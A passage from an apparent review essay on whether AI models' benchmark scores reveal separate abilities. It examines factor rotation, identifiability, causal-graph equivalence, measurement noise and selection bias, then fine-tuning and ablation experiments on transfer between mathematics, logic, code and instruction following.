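
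The training used IFEval's own prompts, so it may have raised IFEval scores more than it raised instruction following. If so, the implied gains in the table are too high, and the check is a weak test of the arrow rather than evidence against it. A better test would train AI models on different instructions and confirm that their instruction following improved on several benchmarks.

Jin and colleagues also compare base models with the instruction-tuned versions on the leaderboard, leaving out those specialised in mathematics. The gains on MATH are larger than in the experiment, especially for Qwen2.5-14B, which goes from 29% to 55%. This comparison is less informative, though, because general instruction tuning often includes mathematics problems. The model reached only 32% after training on instructions alone, which suggests that most of the improvement came from something other than the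 instruction training.

The arrow from general ability to instruction following has no comparable test, because when Jin and colleagues tried fine-tuning on BBH, BBH scores hardly improved. They suggest that general ability depends mostly on pretraining compute, and advise developers with enough money to scale up pretraining to improve other abilities as well. Larger AI models do tend to score higher on many benchmarks, but the graph is not good evidence for this advice. All the descendants of one base model share the same pretraining, so the strengths of the arrows come from differences that arose afterwards.

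### Has anyone repeated it?

As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated this graph or applied Hierarchical Component Analysis to AI models' abilities again. Later studies on related questions don't use scores to infer which abilities affect which. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates correlations among four abilities, each tied to one benchmark. It finds that mathematics is strongly associated with the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning is more closely linked to model size. This doesn't show whether either ability affects the other, because two abilities that respond differently to data and size could still be causally linked.

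Other researchers start with a graph instead of searching for one. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) breaks each task for AI models that handle images and text into smaller tasks, and draws an arrow wherever one relies on another's result. Such a graph can help locate the step at which a model failed, but its arrows connect steps in a task rather than abilities, and several steps may need the same ability. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, first arrange abilities in four layers, from perception to application, and then train small AI models to test whether practice at some lower-level skills improves reasoning.

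## Which structures can the data not tell apart?

Some of the disagreements so far come from small samples, and larger samples would settle them. Others would remain however many AI models researchers tested, because two different structures can imply exactly the same data. Similarly, if you know only that two numbers add up to 10, checking the sum again won't show whether they are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, but learning their difference will.

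A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) distinguishes statistical from causal identifiability. Statistical identifiability concerns the factors and their loadings, causal identifiability concerns which factors cause which, and a study can have either without the other.

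### Rotated factors

Here are two sets of loadings for the same three tests. In each set, the two factors are uncorrelated.

| Test | French factor | Arithmetic factor | General factor | Contrast factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Checking French invoices | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |

You can find the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. The correlation between French reading and invoices is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 using the French and arithmetic factors, and 0.57 × 0.85 = 0.48 using the general and contrast factors. The correlation between French reading and arithmetic is zero with either pair of factors.

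The French and arithmetic factors look like two separate abilities, with invoices requiring both. The other pair looks like a general ability that helps with everything, plus a tendency to be better at arithmetic than at French. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns one description into the other, and every other angle gives another that fits equally well. If both factors follow bell curves, a plot of the AI models' levels on them is a round cloud, which looks the same from every direction.

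Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, notes that m factors, each with a variance of 1, need at least m² − m further restrictions to fix their rotation. This minimum grows from 2 for two factors to 56 for the eight that Maimon and colleagues report. Requiring the eight factors to be uncorrelated provides 28 of these, and the analyst's rule for choosing a rotation has to provide the rest.

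Anchor tests, which each depend on only one factor, can fix the rotation. Moran and Aragam describe a method that requires at least two anchor tests for each factor, though the analyst needn't know beforehand which tests they are. In the example, adding a second French test and a second arithmetic test like the ones in the table would give the French and arithmetic factors two anchors each. The contrast factor would still have none, so the method would rule out the description that includes it.

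AI benchmarks probably contain few true anchors, meaning tests that depend on only one ability. Almost every benchmark requires a model to understand a question and answer in a particular format. If a general ability affects every test, no test can be an anchor for a narrower ability. Sums written only in digits may come close to being anchors.

The shape of the data can also help. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) shows that varimax, a common way of rotating factors, can recover the original factors if they are independent and heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than on a bell curve. The plotted data then form arms, like those of a plus sign, along the correct axes. A factor that is exactly zero in more than five-sixths of cases is always heavy-tailed.

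Heavy tails are quite plausible among the descendants of one base model, since most fine-tuning runs will barely change a model's French and a few will change it a lot. Independent factors are less plausible, because a larger model is usually better at many things at once and a failed training run can damage many abilities together. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to tables with missing entries, which are common on leaderboards, but it also requires independent factors.

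Analysts can instead fix the rotation by convention, as principal component analysis does. The result is unique, but Moran and Aragam point out that the components often have no clear interpretation.

### An AI model's level on a factor

Even if we knew every loading exactly, the test scores would not determine each AI model's level on the factor. The statistician Edwin Wilson raised this problem in his review of Spearman's *The Abilities of Man*, where he noted that more than one constructed variable could serve as g.

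The earlier example with four tests and loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 shows why. For each AI model, the factor equation has four known scores and five unknowns: the model's ability and the leftover part of each score. The best weighted sum of the scores correlates at 0.94 with the ability, so it accounts for 88% of the ability's variance.

Now give every AI model a random number that has nothing to do with its scores, scaled to supply the missing 12%. Adding these numbers to the weighted sums produces a variable that meets every requirement of the factor equation. Subtracting them produces another. Peeters gives the correlation between two such opposite versions as

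2ρ² − 1

where ρ is the correlation between the weighted sum and the factor. Here it is 0.77, so two equally valid sets of ability levels could rank the AI models rather differently.

The two versions correlate much less when the factor is weak. If ρ² is 0.5, they are uncorrelated. If we treat the reliabilities that Hardy and colleagues report as estimates of ρ², opposite versions of their general factor would correlate at 0.70, but opposite versions of their four weakest benchmark factors at −0.42 to −0.50.

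Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. In the 1980s, David Bartholomew argued that it is ordinary uncertainty about each case, which an analyst can report as a margin of error. Peeters objects that it also affects what a factor means, because very different variables can have the same loadings. Margins of error seem sufficient for ranking AI models, but they don't help with naming a factor "reasoning" based on the tests that load on it.

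The remedy is to use many more tests. Going from four tests to forty, with the same mix of loadings, raises the correlation between opposite versions from 0.77 to 0.97. Peeters shows that the problem disappears as the number of tests grows without limit.

Researchers can realistically test AI models on thousands of questions, because the models don't get tired. Hardy and colleagues used only a small set of questions in each analysis, so their weak factors might become clearer with more. But the extra questions would measure more precisely whatever a benchmark's questions have in common, which could just as easily be an answer format as an ability.

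### Higher-order, bifactor or network?

An analyst can rewrite any higher-order structure as a bifactor one using the Schmid-Leiman transformation, which *A Schmid-Leiman based transformation resulting in perfect inter-correlations* (2015) describes. Suppose a planning test loads 0.8 on planning, and planning loads 0.71 on general ability. The test's loading on the general factor is then 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57. The part of planning that general ability doesn't explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.71²), or about 0.70, so the test's loading on the specific factor is 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56.

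A second planning test, with a loading of 0.6 on planning, has loadings of 0.42 on general ability and 0.42 on the planning-specific factor. The ratio between these two loadings is the same for every planning test, because general ability affects the tests only through planning. An ordinary bifactor model doesn't require equal ratios, so for 12 tests of four abilities it has 24 loadings to estimate, compared with 16 in the higher-order model.

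The higher-order structure is therefore a special case of the bifactor one and can never fit the correlations better. If the ratios are equal, we cannot tell the two apart from correlations alone. That would take an experiment that changed an AI model's general ability while holding its planning constant, and it is hard to see how a developer could do this.

If the ratios are unequal, the higher-order structure is wrong, but the bifactor one isn't necessarily right. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) compared the two on 58 sets of human test data from about 1.7 million people, and the bifactor model fitted better in more than 90% of comparisons. Cucina and Byle also describe a simulation in which the higher-order structure was true, yet fit measures such as CFI and RMSEA favoured the bifactor model 64% to 83% of the time. They argue that this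 bias alone can't explain why the bifactor model fitted the human data better so consistently.

Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, suggest another explanation, that the earlier bias came from choosing between models with CFI and similar measures, which are not meant for that purpose. They simulated 3,000 sets of scores on a 15-part intelligence test, a third each from a higher-order structure, a bifactor structure, and a network in which the tests are linked directly, without factors. When the scores came from the higher-order structure, the higher-order model always had a better BIC than the bifactor model and nearly always had a better AIC.

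When the data came from the network model, however, the bifactor model beat the higher-order one on every criterion every time. A bifactor model is flexible enough to fit many patterns that other structures produced. Kan and colleagues think a network is the more likely explanation for the human data, because a true bifactor model should fit almost perfectly and the published bifactor models don't.

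The bifactor model that Hardy and colleagues prefer for AI models also fits imperfectly, and the six structures they compared did not include a network. The bifactor model's success is therefore weak evidence that AI models have one general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark.

Adding a network to the comparison would be easy, and in the simulations AIC and BIC usually identified the true structure when it was among the candidates. But a network and a factor sometimes imply identical correlations. In the theory of mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and then raise one another. If the starting levels of four abilities vary equally, and each ability gains 0.2 points for every point of each of the others, all the correlations between them end up at 0.67. A single general factor with loadings of 0.82 produces the same correlations.

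Training could distinguish these two explanations. In the network, training that adds 1 point to one ability's starting level ends up raising that ability by 1.25 points and each of the others by 0.42. If the abilities share only a common cause, training that acts on one ability alone leaves the others unchanged.

### Graphs that imply the same correlations

Causal discovery has a similar problem. The earlier chain runs from reading through instruction following to mathematics, with strengths of 0.7 and 0.6. Reversing both arrows gives the same correlations, and so does making instruction following a common cause of reading and mathematics.

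Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. They fit the same correlations but predict different results from training. The table shows the predicted effects of raising one ability by one standard deviation.

| Causal graph | Raise reading: effect on mathematics | Raise instruction following: effect on reading | Raise instruction following: effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading → instructions → mathematics | 0.42 | 0 | 0.6 |
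| Mathematics → instructions → reading | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reading ← instructions → mathematics | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Algorithms such as PC therefore report a set of equivalent graphs, drawn as one graph with some arrowheads missing. Zheng and colleagues warn that people easily read too much into these drawings.

When an arrow connects every pair of abilities, the correlations fit every possible causal order equally well. Three abilities can be ordered in six ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Jin and colleagues estimated a graph of this kind for three abilities, so the correlations across one base model's descendants could not have revealed the order. Their method needed non-Gaussian data and several base models.

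Benchmark scores often meet LiNGAM's condition that the noise does not follow a bell curve, especially near 0% or 100%, where scores have little room to vary on one side. But relationships between scores also tend to curve there, and LiNGAM assumes they are linear. A more dependable method is an experiment that raises instruction following alone and then measures reading and mathematics, which would distinguish all three graphs, as the table shows.

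### Noise that looks like an arrow

Everything in the last example assumed perfect measurement. Suppose instead that the test of instruction following has a reliability of 0.8, so a fifth of the variance in its scores is noise. Its correlations with reading and mathematics shrink from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.626 and 0.537, while reading and mathematics still correlate at 0.42. The partial correlation between reading and mathematics, which should be zero, is now

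(0.42 − 0.626 × 0.537) / √((1 − 0.626²) · (1 − 0.537²)) = 0.13

Some of the connection through instruction following remains, and PC would interpret it as a direct link between reading and mathematics.

A larger sample makes this mistake more likely. With 1,500 AI models, a partial correlation counts as different from zero once it exceeds about 0.05, so PC would almost always draw the false link. With 29 models, the threshold is about 0.37, and PC would leave out the link roughly nine times in ten, but only because the sample is too small to detect the partial correlation.

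Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, give a formula for the case in which the middle variable correlates at ρ with both of the others:

false partial correlation = γ²ρ² / (1 + γ² − ρ²)

Here γ² is the noise variance divided by the variance of the quantity being measured. The result is zero with no noise and approaches ρ², the full correlation between the outer two variables, as the noise grows. Zhang and colleagues show that noise can also make LiNGAM give wrong results, because it makes the prediction errors depend on the predictor even in the true causal direction.

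If the amount of noise is known, researchers can correct for it. Dividing 0.626 and 0.537 by √0.8 restores the original 0.7 and 0.6 and removes the false link. Researchers can estimate the noise in an AI benchmark by splitting its questions in half and comparing the two scores. With a reliability of 0.97, the median for Ilić and Gignac's tests, the false partial correlation in the example would be only 0.02, which is usually too small to detect even with 1,500 AI models.

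Reliability only reveals errors that change from one set of questions to another. Suppose 80% of the variance in a test comes from instruction following and 20% from familiarity with the kinds of instruction that test uses most. Scores on its two halves could agree almost perfectly, yet the test would produce the same false link of 0.13. Detecting this would take several benchmarks of instruction following, and the Open LLM Leaderboard has only one.

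Statisticians have also tried to work without knowing how much noise the measurements contain. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) proposes a practical correction and tests it with one algorithm on simulated data and protein measurements. Zhang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the data can still reveal at least part of the causal graph. But according to *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022), one earlier set of identifiability results is correct in theory but far from achievable in practice.

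### Which AI models are in the table

Researchers usually study AI models that someone chose to release, and often only the best of those. This selection can make abilities look separate, or even opposed, when they are not, as the earlier example of MATH and MuSR suggested. The table shows how large the effect can be if the levels of two abilities follow bell curves and a researcher keeps only the 10% of AI models with the highest total of the two.

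| Correlation among all AI models | Correlation among the top tenth |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |

Someone who compared only the leading models could conclude that two abilities were unrelated when they correlate at 0.7 overall.

Selection can also affect causal graphs. Removing AI models because of their scores is a form of selection, so it may have contributed to the change of sign that Jin and colleagues found when they excluded models that scored worse than their base model.

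An analyst who knows the selection rule can sometimes correct for it. For example, a correlation of −0.33 in the top tenth implies one of 0.5 overall, provided the bell-curve assumption holds. This could work for a published top-100 list, but not for developers' private decisions about which models to release, which require a method such as FCI. It would be better if a developer published scores for every model it trained, including the failures. Developers have the data, but few would have much reason to publish it.

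### Abilities mixed with their causes

Jin and colleagues used a method called Hierarchical Component Analysis. Even with unlimited data, it recovers each ability only as a mixture of that ability and the ones above it in the causal order.

Write G for general ability, I for instruction following and M for mathematics. For the descendants of Llama-3-8B, the estimated equation is

M = 0.27·I + 0.06·G + source

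Now define a different ability, M\* = M − 0.4·I. Its equation is

M\* = −0.13·I + 0.06·G + source

Each benchmark score is still a weighted sum of three abilities, the sources are the same, and the causal order is unchanged. The two versions therefore fit the scores equally well, although their arrows from instruction following are quite different:

| Base model | Arrow from I to M | Arrow from I to M\* |
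|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Instruction following helps mathematics in all four base models if mathematics is M, but harms it in the two Llama models if mathematics is M\*. The scores therefore do not determine the sign of the arrow from instruction following to mathematics. They do determine how the arrow differs between base models, since it is 0.32 higher for Qwen2.5-7B than for Llama-3-8B in both columns.

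Jin and colleagues chose the version that best matches the MATH benchmark, which is a sensible way to name an ability. But M\* could also sensibly be interpreted as mathematical ability without the part of the MATH score that comes from understanding the task and formatting the answer.

Other methods have this problem too. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, prove that when populations differ only in how strongly abilities affect each other, the data can reveal the causal graph, but some mixing is unavoidable. An ability can be mixed with one of its causes whenever that cause also directly affects everything the ability affects. In a graph with all possible arrows, this is true of every pair. If general ability affected mathematics only through instruction following, instruction following would be identifiable, but mathematics could still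 be mixed with instruction following.

Jin and Syrgkanis call fine-tuning a soft intervention because it can change how much instruction following depends on general ability without removing the dependence. A hard intervention would remove it by setting an AI model's instruction following to a level that doesn't depend on its general ability. Moran and Aragam describe proofs that one hard intervention on each hidden factor can be enough to identify the causal graph. But Jin and Syrgkanis doubt that researchers can often do this, since they would have to change one hidden factor, and nothing else, before knowing what the factors are.

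An anchor test for mathematics would be more practical. Researchers could rewrite the MATH questions in the simplest wording and accept correct answers in any format. If the new scores no longer depended directly on instruction following, researchers could use them to work out how much instruction following to subtract from M.

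## When one ability is changed, what happens to the others?

The AI models on a leaderboard differ in size, age, training data and developer, so it is hard to tell why their scores on two tests correlate. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by training a copy of one base model on mathematics and comparing it with the original on other tests. Both have the same architecture, pretraining and number of parameters, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores. The researchers can also train another copy on code and test it on mathematics, to find out whether each ability affects the other.

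Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, did both kinds of study and got different answers. They first compared 18 published models with the models they were built from. Those trained only on code gained 15.4 percentage points on mathematics, while those trained only on mathematics gained 4.8 on code. They then trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain, with the same settings. In these copies, training on mathematics improved performance on code more than training on code improved performance on mathematics. The published models had different starting points and training recipes, which could easily explain the first result.

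### Double dissociation

A single experiment can still be misleading. Suppose an AI model has one general capacity, and planning questions need 80% of it while reading questions need 40%. Damage that removes 30% of the capacity will ruin the model's planning but leave its reading intact. The damage will seem to have hit a planning unit, even though the model doesn't have one.

But no amount of damage to a single capacity can ruin reading and spare planning. If researchers find one change that harms planning but not reading, and another that does the reverse, they can rule out a single capacity behind both. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Sternberg's two manipulations must meet the same requirement, and researchers can test for the pattern with training as well as with damage. The two abilities may still share some mechanisms, as long as each also depends on something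 the other does not.

AI models suit these experiments better than people do. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that researchers who study humans have to rely on accidents such as brain damage, or on coarse stimulation from outside the skull. In an AI model, they can switch off any component, test the model on a thousand questions, and switch the component back on.

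### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Another learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. These are some of their scores, in percent:

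| Benchmark | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both copies improved about equally at mathematics, but only the one that learned by imitation got worse at programming and following instructions. These losses come from how the model learned, because if better mathematical ability caused them, both copies would show them. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 published models, where reinforcement learning on mathematics usually improved performance on other tasks and imitation often made it worse.

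A later test makes reinforcement learning look less harmless. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on problems from the same dataset, and the model's IFEval score fell from 66% to 60%. They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, whose scores often changed in the opposite direction. Planning rose by 12 points in Qwen and fell by 4 in Gemma, while the use of software tools fell by 8 points in Qwen and rose by 9 in Gemma. However, Gemma gained only 2 points on MATH500, probably because its developer had already tuned it, so it is hard to attribute its other changes to better mathematics.

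The planning scores also depend on the test conditions. Before any training on mathematics, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7% on ACPBench in the original study and 54.3% in the later one. After reinforcement learning, it scored about the same in both (65% and 66%). The gain was therefore 55 points in the original study and 12 in the later one, and most of the larger gain probably reflects how the researchers prompted and graded the base model.

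### Transfer in both directions

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles covered 36 other types of problem. The table shows the change in each test score in percentage points.

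| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training transfers unequally between domains. Logic training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training had little effect on the logic score. Every kind of training improved mathematics, so it fails the test of double dissociation with every other domain.

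Science and logic come closest to passing. Science training hardly affected logic. Logic training added 13.4 points in science, but this only raised the model's score from 8% to 21.5% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The model may have learned only to give answers that the grader could read.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, code and science improved when the models trained on other domains. Logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output improved mostly when the models trained on those same tasks. The paper suggests that pretraining includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training can bring these skills out, whereas a model has to learn the others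 from scratch.

That is plausible, but difficulty may explain part of the divide. Within mathematics and code, easy tests improved a lot after training on other domains, and hard ones improved much less. The hardest tests, including some logic tests, barely changed. Difficulty can't fully explain the result on Yang and colleagues' logic test, since the model reached 98% on it after the right training.

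The effect on other abilities also depends on how hard the training problems are. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 16% to 22%, but its score on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming, fell from 82% to 73%. Someone who tried only one of these datasets could have reached a different conclusion about how training on mathematics affects coding.

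Some of the asymmetry may arise because some tasks contain others. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine several skills carries over to the separate skills more readily than the other way round. Training an AI model to check French invoices also trains it in French and arithmetic, but training it in each separately doesn't teach it to combine them.

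### Learning the format

An AI model can score much higher on a test by learning how to present its answers. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) took a base version of Qwen2.5-7B and a version that already followed instructions, and trained both on code but no puzzles. They then tested them on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. The base model's score rose from 0.3% to 31.2%, while the other version's rose only from 31.5% to 32.1%. Code training probably taught the base model to answer in the expected form and added almost nothing to its logic. On knights and knaves, another logic puzzle, the base model's score fell from 18% to 14%.

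A drop in score can be equally misleading. Training on an arithmetic game lowered the base model's HumanEval score from 70% to 24%, but lowered the instruction-following version's score by only 3 points.

After the instruction-following version had trained on knights and knaves, Li, Pan and colleagues also tested it on MATH500, changing only the template around the questions. It scored 73.2% with the template used in training and 1.8% with a different one. The parameters were identical, so its mathematical ability can't have changed.

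Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with models that already follow instructions, or by training past the early gains that come from learning the format. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained each model until its scores levelled off, and checked that the larger model, which followed instructions better from the start, gave similar results. The divide they found between domains is therefore more trustworthy than the large gains reported elsewhere for base models.

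### Forgetting and trade-offs

If training a model on mathematics lowers its science score, the two abilities might compete for the same parameters, or the model might have forgotten some science because its training no longer included any.

Yang and colleagues' results favour forgetting over competition for limited room. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained on science alone. A model trained on mathematics first scored 2.5 points higher in science than the science-only model. Training on mathematics, science and logic together gave 40% in science and 95% in logic, compared with 38% and 88% for models trained on each subject alone. Competition for limited room should have lowered the science and logic scores, but only the mathematics score fell, by about 2 points.

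A model whose score falls may not have forgotten the subject. In the later test by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the copy of Qwen that learned mathematics by imitation scored zero on HaluEval and on a set of science questions. HaluEval's questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A zero suggests that the model no longer gave answers the grader could use. On the science questions, it may have reached the test's limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) before finishing its answers, because it had learned to write long solutions.

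### New abilities or new habits?

Training can also change which existing methods an AI model tries first. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared a model's solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Most of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model had also tried in 16 attempts, but 12.7% did not.

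They also counted how many problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2024, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but reduced the number of problems solved at least once from 27 to 25 out of 30. On AIME 2025, the number solved at least once rose from 23 to 25. These two-problem changes are tiny, which suggests that the model mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

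This may explain why training on logic puzzles can improve a model's mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles. The share of hard olympiad problems it solved within 32 attempts rose by 7 points after it imitated worked solutions, and by another 6 after reinforcement learning. They attribute the gains to steps used in both puzzles and mathematics, such as calculating something and then checking it. The reinforcement learning also made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or go back and try again. If they are right, the puzzle training improved a few general habits that mathematics also needs, rather than mathematical ability itself.

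### Removing an ability

Researchers can also disable part of an AI model and measure how much its performance drops. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, did this for ten abilities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each ability, they had another AI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Human experts shown a sample of the questions matched them to the intended ability 92% of the time.

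The next step was to find the parameters that matter most for those questions. For each parameter θ, the importance score is

|∂L/∂θ · θ|

where L is the model's error on the questions. The derivative is how quickly the error changes as the parameter changes, so multiplying it by θ estimates how much the error would change if θ were zero. Kim, Shim and colleagues then set the top 1.024% to zero, counting only parameters in the layers that process each token separately. They left alone the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Finally, they measured what share of the model's above-chance score it had lost:

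impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

The table shows this share for four of the ten abilities, and the range for all ten.

| Ability removed | GSM8K (word problems) | LogiQA (logic) | Logical deduction | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 6.0% | −0.3% | 6.9% | 22.7% |
| Deductive reasoning | 7.5% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
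| Knowledge recall | 9.1% | −1.0% | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| Relationships between things | 8.7% | −0.7% | 4.5% | 32.8% |
| Range for all ten | 4.4% to 9.1% | −1.0% to 3.3% | 1.1% to 6.9% | 4.7% to 32.8% |

Kim, Shim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities. However, removing any one ability has nearly the same effect on GSM8K, and removing quantitative reasoning harms performance on these arithmetic problems less than removing knowledge does. The ten sets of parameters may overlap, or may all include some that the model needs to answer any multiple-choice question.

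The large effects on HumanEval can be explained similarly. A program usually fails if any part of it is wrong, so almost any damage will show up there first, just as damage to a single capacity ruins planning before reading. The paper's explanation is that programming needs a broad set of skills, and the results fit both explanations. There is also a hint of a double dissociation. Removing deductive reasoning harms logical deduction more than removing relationships does (6.8% against 4.5%), but harms programming much less. However, the difference on logical deduction is small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

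The paper does not report the effect of setting the same number of randomly chosen parameters to zero, which would be a helpful comparison. If that also lowered the model's GSM8K score by 6%, the profile for that benchmark would mean very little. An even better comparison would remove parameters that matter for multiple-choice questions in general, since removing these probably does more damage than removing random ones.

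The choice of layers also matters a lot. When the researchers removed the top 1.024% of all parameters, including those in attention layers, the model's GSM8K score fell from 77% to about 10%, whether they targeted quantitative reasoning or recall of a passage.

Kim, Shim and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other AI models and found an average similarity of 0.64 between profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1. They interpret this as broad agreement, but it isn't evidence that the three models are organised alike. Under their formula, two unrelated profiles would score about 0.8 if their values were spread evenly.

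### Specialised units

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) has a more informative comparison. For each of 46 tasks, in six AI models, it disables the 0.1% of neurons (small computing units) that matter most for the task, then tests the model on tasks from the same domain and from other domains. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% within the same domain and by much less across domains. General damage would have affected both about equally, so this is good evidence of some specialisation.

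The study also found a double dissociation in what the damaged models wrote. Models without the neurons for language tasks made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned correctly, while models without the neurons for physical reasoning wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This evidence comes from reading samples of the output rather than from scores.

Language may also consist of separable abilities. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares damaged AI models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. When the researchers disabled attention heads (parts of the attention layers) in Llama-2-7B-chat, it told the story of Cinderella in fragments, as people with Broca's aphasia do. When they altered the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B, its story was fluent but irrelevant, as in Wernicke's aphasia. These two examples resemble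 a double dissociation, but they come from different models and different kinds of intervention, so they can't establish one on their own.

### Operations that several tasks share

A model with specialised neurons may also have shared ones. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) looked inside AI models for small operations that several tasks might use. In one task, the model reads a table of people and reports a detail, such as the job of the first person listed. The paper divides this task into SELECT, which picks the person, and LOAD, which looks up the detail.

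To test the division, the researchers copied a model's internal state after it had selected Alice in one table, and inserted that state into a run where the model was looking up Bob's city in another table. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B answered with Alice's city from the second table every time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 83% of the time. The copied state therefore carried the choice of person, but not the answer or the detail requested.

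Chen and colleagues then found the operations LOAD, ADD and COMPARE in separate tasks. They linked the three to solve a new task, correcting a sensor reading and comparing the result, without fitting any of the operations to it. The chain was right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a reference that used the model's own internal states. When they changed a value at the start of the chain, the final answer changed as it should in 99% of cases.

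An operation like LOAD could be part of reading, arithmetic and planning at once, much like the shared elements in Thomson's theory of the general factor. But the experiments cover only highly structured tasks and don't show how much of an ordinary benchmark score depends on such operations. Researchers could investigate this by disabling LOAD and checking whether scores fall on every benchmark that requires looking something up.

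### Comparison with the factors

The experiments and the factor analyses agree most closely about instruction following. Hardy and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the factor for IFEval by nearly two standard deviations and had little effect on general ability. In the experiments, training Qwen3-14B to imitate mathematical solutions improved its mathematics while its IFEval score fell, and the instruction training by Jin and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's IFEval score without changing its mathematics. These results form a double dissociation across two base models, although a change in answer format could account for some of the fall in Qwen3-14B's IFEval score.

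Although the gains in mathematics from every kind of training look like the effect of a general factor, the pattern of gains in Yang and colleagues' experiment depended heavily on the training domain. A general factor should raise scores in the same proportions whatever the domain. A correlation also can't represent the asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

The disagreement is sharpest for narrow skills. Training on 5,000 problems raised a small AI model's score on knights and knaves puzzles from 21% to 98%, but raised its score on other puzzles by only 3 points. If no developer had trained on such problems, scores on them might well follow the general factor, and an analyst would have no reason to suspect a separate skill. Once some developers train on these problems and others don't, the scores should correlate less with the general factor.
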